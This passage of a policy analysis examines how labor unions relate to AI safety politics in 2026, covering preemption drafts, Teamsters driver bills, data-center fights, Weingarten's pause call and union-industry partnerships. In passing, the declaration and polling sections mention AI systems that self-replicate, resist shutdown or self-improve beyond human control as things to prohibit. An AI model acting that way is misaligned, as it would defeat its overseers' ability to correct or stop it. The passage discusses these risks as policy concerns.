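The next attempt put that coalition under more strain. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have blocked state laws on AI *development* for three years but left alone laws on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A federal version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Large developers would have had to publish how they handle catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than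 50 people or doing over $1 billion in property damage. Violations of the safety rules could have cost them up to $1 million a day.

Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named labor unions among the groups in what it called a revolt against the draft, and reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Unions could seemingly have accepted the draft, since it would have kept state limits on what employers do with AI, and the laws at risk were mostly the safety movement's. Their opposition is some evidence against the worry that unions would trade away limits on AI development as soon as the limits on employers were safe, but it isn't strong evidence, because nobody offered them anything new in exchange.

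Safety groups did most of the public campaigning against the draft's preemption clause. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake," and his group had already bought advertisements in Trahan's home state of Massachusetts. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought preemption was too much to concede in return. Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after talking with a chatbot, objected to a similar bargain. "We don't trade lives," she said in Curi (2026), *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI*, referring to the idea of accepting a bad AI law in return for a good law on children and social media.

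*To Wary Working People, AI Preemption Is the New Nafta* (Perriello, 2026) compares AI preemption to NAFTA, the 1994 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. This is probably the comparison that matters most to union members, many of whom blame NAFTA for factory closures that leaders of both parties told them to accept. Those members can distrust a federal deal with the AI industry without believing in rogue AI.

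### Drivers

The Teamsters' campaign for human operators is more clearly labor's own than any other campaign in this section. The union wants a trained person aboard autonomous trucks and, more recently, robotaxis. It has had far more success with legislators than with governors.

| State | What the bill would do | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2023 (AB 316) | Require a human safety operator in heavy autonomous vehicles | Newsom vetoed it |
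| California, 2024 (AB 2286) | Much the same | Newsom vetoed it |
| Kentucky, 2024 (HB 7) | Allow driverless vehicles, with a human in the heaviest trucks until July 2026 | Became law over Governor Andy Beshear's veto |
| Colorado, 2025 (HB25-1122) | Require a licensed commercial driver in autonomous trucks | Governor Jared Polis vetoed it |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | Require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles | Introduced with Teamsters support |

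The union had strong support in California's Senate, which passed the first of these bills by 36 votes to 2. Newsom replied that state regulators already had the power to keep unsafe trucks off the road. Both he and Polis are Democrats who govern states with large technology industries, and neither seems to have suffered much politically for siding against the union. Labor did better in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a plan to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City in February 2026 because it lacked support in the legislature. Transit workers and taxi drivers had opposed the plan.

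The industry responds that human drivers are the danger. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, reported in 2025 that over nearly 57 million miles, its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. That is a strong argument against requiring a driver in every robotaxi, since the cost of drivers could keep the safer cars off the road. The data are much weaker evidence about loaded trucks at highway speed. Aurora, which began driverless freight runs in Texas in 2025, soon put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request.

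Requiring a human driver removes most of the savings from automating trucks, so these bills would work almost as bans. But even a national version wouldn't constrain frontier AI development, because companies don't need permission to run driverless trucks in order to build general-purpose models.

After the vetoes, Newsom issued an executive order on AI. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, told Axios that it was "just more research, and what we need is action."

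### A ban on superintelligence

In March 2026, three labor organizations signed a much stronger statement, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Most of its 33 principles are about children, privacy, monopoly and legal liability, but two would directly limit AI development. One would prohibit work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is "broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The other would forbid designing systems that can "self-replicate, autonomously self-improve, resist shutdown, or control weapons of mass destruction."

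The Future of Life Institute announced the declaration after workshops and a final meeting in New Orleans. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that the supporting organizations included the AFT, SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute. Daron Acemoglu signed as an individual.

The AFL-CIO did not sign the Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration*, but its Tech Institute did, and added a statement supporting "the spirit" of the principles. One version of the declaration describes all signatories that way, so the wording is less evasive than it looks. In its statement, the Tech Institute listed eight policies for governments to pursue, including stronger bargaining rights, limits on harmful uses of AI at work, copyright protection and better training. None would limit how powerful an AI system may become. The closest is a demand for "worker voice within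 AI R&D," which would give workers a say in what companies build but wouldn't necessarily stop any development. The Tech Institute also stressed the technology's limitations, which is an odd emphasis alongside a ban on superintelligence.

The AFL-CIO's own positions are narrower still, and those reviewed here do not commit it to slowing AI development. Its October 2025 principles, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), concern rules for workplaces and public agencies, with worker input from research to deployment. North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention* lists the AI measures delegates adopted in June 2026, including required bargaining over technological change, curbs on surveillance and protection for creative workers, but neither a pause in development nor a limit on frontier models. AFL-CIO president Liz Shuler told Semafor after the convention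 that unions would try to shape state and local AI laws and make AI a key election issue.

The letter to Congress is the best guide to what the two movements currently agree on. Safety groups and the AFL-CIO as a whole both signed it. It covers surveillance, discrimination, livelihoods and preemption, but contains no limit on AI development and no mention of catastrophe. The safety groups joined a labor coalition on labor's terms. They gained help against preemption and may have gained goodwill, but they didn't get the AFL-CIO to ask for anything on frontier AI.

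Money for displaced workers attracts more union support. In September 2026, Senator Mark Kelly proposed a fund for retraining and a stronger safety net, paid for by a tax on big technology companies. Teamsters president Sean O'Brien and AFT president Randi Weingarten praised it in Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Sterri and Skjelbred feared that this kind of aid would reduce the anger behind a backlash.

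### Weingarten's call for a pause

Weingarten (2026) has since gone further than any of these texts. On December 1, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, she called for an "immediate pause on the development and deployment of frontier AI systems" whose dangers could be catastrophic or existential. The pause would last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards" exist. She also wrote, "We must prohibit recursive self-improvement," meaning AI systems independently improving their own capabilities beyond meaningful human control.

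Leicht had warned that labs could satisfy angry workers by limiting deployment alone. Weingarten's demand would rule that out because it covers development as well as deployment, and its ban on self-improvement targets work a lab could do in private. Someone would still have to decide which systems are dangerous enough to count, and most of the dispute would be over that decision.

Her reasons are not mainly about jobs, either. She cites warnings from people inside the AI companies, competition that pushes safety aside and what she sees as the government's failure to act. VitalLaw's *AFT president says 'AI safety must be the priority'* reported that she had already written in September that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction." She also worries that the industry's debts could bring down the financial system and her members' pensions with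 it.

How far the call commits the union is less clear. In July, AFT delegates had adopted a long resolution, AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. It covers bargaining rights, a "tech tax," a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16 and opposition to unrestricted AI in warfare. It also asks for democratic oversight of AI development, but not for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Weingarten is therefore well ahead of what her convention voted for. The declaration her union signed in March comes closer, since it would ban superintelligence and self-improving designs, but it doesn't call for an immediate pause on frontier AI. She defends the AFT's work with AI companies in the same essay. And she had said over the summer that the union does not support a national data center moratorium, according to Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the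 Fight Against AI?*

No law has followed yet, but the president of a large national union has asked for a real limit on AI development, for reasons that a safety researcher would recognize. The arguments of the alliance's critics had given little reason to expect this.

### Populist conservatives

Any federal limit on AI will probably need some Republican votes. Unions can't supply many of those, but populist conservatives might. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed the declaration. Bannon then shared a stage with Senator Bernie Sanders at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on September 15, 2026, another Future of Life Institute event. Weingarten was one of several labor leaders on the program, along with clergy, actors, Senator Blackburn and a former Anthropic researcher.

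Sanders and Bannon agreed that technology companies have too much power but disagreed about almost everything that a pause would require. Sanders wanted President Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the AI industry from China and cut off its supply of American chips before turning to regulation at home. Cutting off chips could slow Chinese developers, but it would not slow American ones and would make a treaty harder to get.

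Sanders also said he would introduce a bill with Representative Greg Casar to ban the development of superintelligence. The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026). The assembly probably didn't prompt her support, and its union speakers are even less likely to have done so, since some industry leaders had endorsed a slower pace the weekend before, after a series of alarming AI-driven security breaches.

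In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has come closest to combining labor's concerns with those of the safety movement. He has courted the Teamsters and said in 2025 that only humans should drive cars and trucks. That September, he and Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that developers submit advanced systems to a federal program that would test them for risks including loss of control. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies, which signed the declaration, speaks of AI that works for "the good of the family, the good of the American worker." Many in this camp put family and faith first, and it's far from obvious that they would support stronger unions.

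Union leaders also take some risk by appearing with Bannon. The World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026), a hostile account from the far left, reported that Shuler was on the platform too and accused her and Weingarten of joining hands with fascists. Most union members will never read it, but a milder version of its complaint could trouble unions whose members see Bannon as an enemy.

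### Artists and training data

Artists have also tried to constrain AI development by limiting the material that developers can train on. The Human Artistry Campaign began in 2023 as a coalition of music companies, artists' groups and unions, including SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians. Its central demand is that developers get permission to use creative work, and pay for it, before they train on it. The coalition helped pass Tennessee's 2024 law against AI imitations of a person's voice, and in January 2026 about 800 artists joined its advertising campaign under the slogan "Stealing Isn't Innovation."

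A strict permission rule would limit development in a way that no workplace rule does, because a developer could not lawfully train on work it had not licensed. But the coalition includes the big record companies, which have their own strong reasons to want licensing and far more money than the unions. Universal and Warner both settled with AI music companies in late 2025 and agreed to license songs to them, an outcome that resembles the musicians' settlement of the 1940s.

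### Britain and the European Union

In 2025, British artists and creative unions supported a requirement that AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The House of Lords voted for it repeatedly, but the government refused each time and passed its data bill without the requirement.

The Trades Union Congress (TUC) published a complete draft law on AI in 2024. It would require employers to assess the risks of AI systems and consult workers before using them, give people a right to human review of important decisions, and protect workers from unfair dismissal by algorithm. These provisions all concern the use of AI rather than its development. The Labour government left them out of its Employment Rights Act of 2025, which did give unions their new right to enter workplaces.

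European unions have won more through lobbying. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans most emotion-recognition software at work and will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using high-risk systems on them. A separate directive stops delivery and ride-hailing platforms from leaving dismissals to an algorithm. The European Trade Union Confederation now wants a law on algorithmic management that covers all workplaces.

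The AI Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, a milder version of the rule SB 1047's supporters wanted. Unions played only a minor part in getting it. The main fight, in late 2023, was between the European Parliament, which wanted binding rules for these models, and the governments of France, Germany and Italy, which wanted to spare their own AI companies from them.

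## How strong and how united labor is

American unions have been weakening for seventy years, and most of their remaining members work in jobs that have little to do with the AI industry. The members closest to the industry are the construction workers who build its data centers, and they want it to grow.

### Members and money

Union density, the share of employees who belong to a union, was 10.0% in 2025, or 14.7 million people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). In 1983, the first year with comparable figures, it was 20.1%. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) puts the share in the 1950s at roughly a third.

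The decline has at least paused. Unions represented 16.5 million workers in 2025, the most in 16 years, according to EPI's *Union membership rose in 2025*. That total includes some workers who are covered by a contract but haven't joined. The workforce grew too, so the share of workers represented by unions only rose from 11.1% to 11.2%.

The AFL-CIO says its unions represent nearly 15 million people, a total that probably includes retirees, who can vote but can't strike. The government's figure of 14.7 million covers every union in the country, including large ones outside the federation such as the Teamsters and the National Education Association, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

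Union membership varies widely across the workforce. It is 32.9% among government employees and 5.9% in private companies, and about half of all members work in government. Teachers and librarians are among the most unionized workers. The rate is only 0.8% in finance, 1.2% in insurance, and 1.3% in professional and technical services.

If AI displaces analysts, claims processors and junior lawyers first, very few of them will have a union to organize their anger, which is a problem for the theory that job losses will turn labor against frontier AI. Unionizing them after they lose their jobs would be hard, because they would no longer share an employer to bargain with.

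Union density also varies by state, from below 5% to nearly 25%. California and New York together have more than a quarter of the country's union members, and most of the leading American AI labs have their headquarters in California. That should help unions in California, though Governor Newsom's vetoes show that it is far from a guarantee of success. Membership numbers can also understate a union's power when its members work at a bottleneck, as dockworkers do.

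Money is less of a weakness for unions than membership. In recent presidential election cycles, they have put more than $200 million into federal races, and they also supply volunteers. Leading the Future, the pro-AI political network, claims $140 million. But unions have to spread their money over wages, health care, trade and labor law, while the network can spend all of its on AI.

### What workers and voters want

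Many workers are worried about AI, though what they want done about it is less clear. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 employed adults in October 2024, 52% said they were worried about how workplaces would use AI in the future, and about a third expected it to leave them with fewer job opportunities. The survey is two years old, and AI models have improved a lot since.

The AFL-CIO released a newer survey by David Binder Research on May 12, 2026, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. More than 90% of working people favored protections for jobs and privacy, according to the AFL-CIO's *Over 9 in 10 Favor Pro-Worker AI Agenda*. 94% said workers should know if AI is monitoring them, but only 7% of those with jobs said their employer had disclosed how or when AI monitors them.

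There are reasons to discount these numbers somewhat. The press release leaves the methodology to a separate memo, and it combines the new poll with focus groups and with surveys by the progressive pollster Data for Progress. People will usually say yes when a union federation asks whether they want more protection at work. The protections it reports on, such as training, transparency and human oversight, also all limit how AI is used, so the results don't show whether workers want to slow its development.

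The findings on trust are more useful to safety advocates. Unions had a net trust rating of +26, and no other institution scored above zero. The share of independents who trusted unions to protect workers from AI harms was more than four times the share who trusted Democrats and more than five times the share who trusted Republicans. If other polls show the same pattern, unions could carry a message about AI to voters whom neither party can reach.

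The most quoted figure on development limits comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,004 likely voters on February 19–20, 2026. The survey used principles taken almost word for word from the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Of those surveyed, 69% agreed with the ban on superintelligence and 9% disagreed, with a margin of error of 4.7 points, while 76% agreed with the ban on designs that can copy themselves or resist shutdown.

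The institute was promoting the declaration at the time, so it had a stake in the result. People tend to agree with statements pollsters read to them, and it is hard to object to waiting until something is safe. The statement also doesn't mention any downside, such as losing a lead over China. Still, a 60-point gap is too large for wording alone to explain. But the respondents were likely voters in general, so the result doesn't show what union members think.

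Despite this support, extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, Transformer reported. The two results are compatible because most voters will accept a ban on superintelligence when someone describes one to them, but few think about it otherwise, and fewer still would change their vote over it. Elected union leaders face the same problem with members, who may not mind a resolution against superintelligence but will want to hear about their contract.

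Experiments by the political scientist Baobao Zhang give some reason to doubt that fear for jobs could supply the missing intensity. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), Zhang told American workers about the present and future effects of automation on employment. The information convinced them that automation threatened American jobs, but it didn't change their views on welfare, immigration or trade. Zhang wasn't testing support for limits on AI, however, and reading about automation is much milder than losing a job to it. A direct test for the alliance would make some workers more afraid for their jobs and then ask whether they want to restrict employers, products or the training of new models. Leicht would predict support for restricting employers and products.

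Opposition to data centers, by contrast, is both broad and intense. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to local data centers rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July, and a Heatmap Pro poll in August put it at 75%, with more than six in ten Americans strongly opposed, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement*. Most of people's many reasons, which include water and electricity bills, have nothing to do with what the computers are for. But opposing data centers is the one popular cause that could slow frontier AI, and some of labor's strongest unions support the data centers.

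### Why the building trades want data centers

The building trades are the construction unions, such as those of electricians, plumbers and ironworkers. Their members often earn good hourly pay but can't count on steady work, since each job ends when the building is finished. Employers pay into the members' health and pension funds for each hour worked, so a slump in construction hurts retirees too.

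Private nonresidential construction spending, excluding data centers, was down nearly 8% in June 2026 from a year earlier, Mills Rodrigo reported. Data center spending hit a record $6.5 billion in July and accounted for all of that month's growth in nonresidential construction. Over two years, spending on data centers has totaled more than $133 billion. In Northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest clusters of data centers, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW) has taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

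AI companies have turned this shared interest into formal agreements. In March 2026, North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 unions, announced a partnership with OpenAI to train construction workers. In April it announced a labor agreement for the Michigan campus of Stargate, OpenAI and Oracle's data center project. Unions of electricians, plumbers and other trades have since joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in a partnership to fight moratoriums, according to *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026). Law360's *Coalition Shows Tension In Union Response To Data Centers* described such an effort by building trades and businesses as a push for "common-sense" regulation.

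The building trades unions have lost some fights over data centers. In July, Governor Hochul of New York imposed the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers. Weeks later, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had long recruited the industry, paused new grid connections pending an audit. Measures against data centers also did well in the November elections. The most effective resistance to AI infrastructure in 2026 came mainly from people who live near the sites, and they won some of these fights against the unions best placed to help them.

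Other unions do support a national moratorium. Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants backed the bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. None of these unions has members who build data centers, so they lose little by supporting it.

Union officials have disagreed publicly about data centers. In August, Don Slaiman, the political coordinator of IBEW Local 26, wrote in *The New York Times* that people should support data centers if they want to keep streaming films, banking online, hailing an Uber or talking to chatbots. Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied in *The Guardian* in September that labor must unite against data center construction because of the technology it makes possible.

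Slaiman is right that ordinary online services need data centers, but much of the new demand comes from AI, so this is a better reason to keep existing data centers than to build new ones at this pace. Turner judges a data center by what it will be used to build, which is closer to the argument safety advocates need. But office workers have as direct an interest in the outcome as electricians do, and Turner's union is much smaller than the IBEW.

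The AFL-CIO has to hold these unions together. Its June convention easily passed a resolution telling politicians to choose between Big Tech and working people who support "responsible and careful technological change." Yet leaders at the convention opposed the moratorium, and Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO told Axios that data centers would help power hospitals and universities. The federation can demand rules on surveillance and automated firing without upsetting its electricians, but demanding a halt to construction would set one group of members against another.

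The trades' position could change. Jacobin argues that public hostility to data centers gives construction unions leverage to make demands of AI companies, including on safety and job protection. They could refuse to lobby for a company that won't accept outside testing of its models. But the safety demand they are least likely to make is a limit on how much computing power developers may use, because it would mean fewer data centers to build. A recovery in the construction of housing, factories or transmission lines would probably do more to weaken their support for AI than any argument about catastrophic risk.

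### The permitting act

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act shows how this division affects votes in Congress. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, which can delay big energy projects by four years or more. The new act shortens those reviews and the time opponents have to challenge an approval in court. It covers wind, solar, battery storage, transmission lines and gas-fired power plants as well as data centers, and requires data centers to pay the transmission and infrastructure costs tied to their electricity demand.

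The Senate passed the American Affordability and Jobs Act by 62 to 33 on November 19, 2026, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on December 1 (McIntosh, *Lame duck Congress passes permitting reform*, 2026). Nearly all Republicans voted for it, and most Democrats voted against it. President Trump signed it on December 3 (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

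The building trades and the national AFL-CIO supported the permitting bill. The IBEW, which tends to align with electric utilities, had not endorsed it by early October, according to Heatmap News' *The Crucial Hardhat Union That Has Yet to Endorse the Permitting Bill* (2026), but supported it by the time it passed.

The Teamsters also supported the law that makes it easier to build and power the data centers AI runs on, even though they have fought harder than any other union to keep AI from driving trucks. These positions are consistent, because robotaxis take drivers' jobs while data centers don't, at least not directly. They suggest that a union can fight hard against one AI product without opposing the growth of AI in general.

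The opponents included the National Education Association, the Association of Flight Attendants and the West Coast dockworkers' union, the ILWU. Several public-employee unions also objected because the act threatened tens of thousands of federal jobs, according to *Major Unions Express Strong Opposition To BAAJA* (Johnson, 2026), a post on the climate site Hill Heat.

In its letter to the House, the ILWU (2026) objected to faster reviews with less public involvement. It also objected that courts could no longer halt a project solely because an agency had made a mistake in its environmental review, as long as the agency was correcting it. And it regretted the loss of an amendment that would have kept data centers off national forests and other federal land. Sara Nelson, the president of the flight attendants' union, was more pointed about AI, naming "the AI lobby" among the act's biggest supporters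 and writing that the election had shown voters' distrust of AI companies. She proposed federal minimum standards for jobs and the environment instead, with local negotiation over each project.

Both unions said they could support some version of permitting reform, and neither letter mentioned loss of control or any limit on what AI systems can do. Direct criticism of the industry came from outside the unions. In its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), the AI Now Institute, a research group, called the act a "backdoor bailout" of AI that overrides the few powers states, tribes and local governments have over technology companies.

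Labor's response to the act is better evidence of its priorities than of its views on AI, since a pipefitter could support the act for the gas plants and a federal employee could oppose it to save a job in environmental review. Restricting AI infrastructure would have addressed many of labor's stated worries about the technology, but the country's main union federation endorsed the opposite. The act will probably affect frontier AI mostly through electricity, because many data centers stand on private land and need little federal approval, but nearly all new ones need more power.

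### Partnerships with AI companies

Unions outside construction have also made agreements with AI companies. The AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced one in December 2023. Microsoft promised to brief labor leaders on where AI was heading, to bring workers' views into its development, and to work with the federation on policy for technical skills. It also agreed to a framework for staying neutral when its workers organize, building on its 2022 deal with the Communications Workers of America. Workers at several Microsoft video game studios have since unionized.

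In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a national academy to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2026, after months of negotiation, the AFT (2026) and Microsoft announced a safety and privacy standard for schools with "legally enforceable" protections. In November the AFT (2026) announced a "legally binding" agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency, which it said would be enforceable in thousands of schools.

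The union defended the September standard as a response to the lack of any meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools. A company that signs a binding agreement has at least given someone grounds to hold it to its word. Neutrality also has value, because employers' resistance is one of the main reasons organizing drives fail.

Critics see the same agreements as a way for AI companies to buy goodwill. Schools are a large market, and a company that enters in partnership with the teachers' union will meet less resistance. A union that runs its training program on the industry's money could also lose that money by attacking the industry. Arria reported that some leaders who embrace AI have faced pushback from rank-and-file workers.

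The AFT's conduct supports both readings. Weingarten called for a pause about three weeks after the Anthropic agreement, which would be surprising if the companies had bought her. But she also declined to support Sanders's data center moratorium after appearing at the event where he unveiled it. She may have been more concerned about other unions than about the AFT's partners, since backing a moratorium would have threatened electricians' work.

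These agreements affect how schools and employers use AI, but they don't restrict what Microsoft or Anthropic may train. The union leaders who signed them have met the companies' executives and learned how to negotiate with them, which would be useful if those leaders ever wanted to bargain over AI development.

### Pensions

Even union members who will never build a data center have some money invested in AI through their pension funds, which own shares in companies across the stock market. At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. A successful campaign to halt frontier AI would very likely lower their share prices. Mills Rodrigo argues that much of workers' financial future therefore depends on the industry's success, whatever position their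 unions take.

Pension investments probably restrain unions less than jobs do. Many union members have pensions that promise a fixed income, so a fall in share prices hits the fund first and reaches members only if employers or taxpayers can't make up the shortfall. A crash in AI share prices would do the same damage even without a union campaign, and that risk is one of Weingarten's reasons for wanting regulation.

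Union funds can also vote the shares they own. In 2024 an index fund linked to the AFL-CIO asked Apple's shareholders to demand a report on the company's use of AI, and the proposal won more than a third of the votes, a strong result for one that management opposed. Union funds could go further and ask AI companies whose shares they hold to allow outside tests of new models before release. But they are minority owners, and at companies like Meta and Alphabet the founders control most of the votes.
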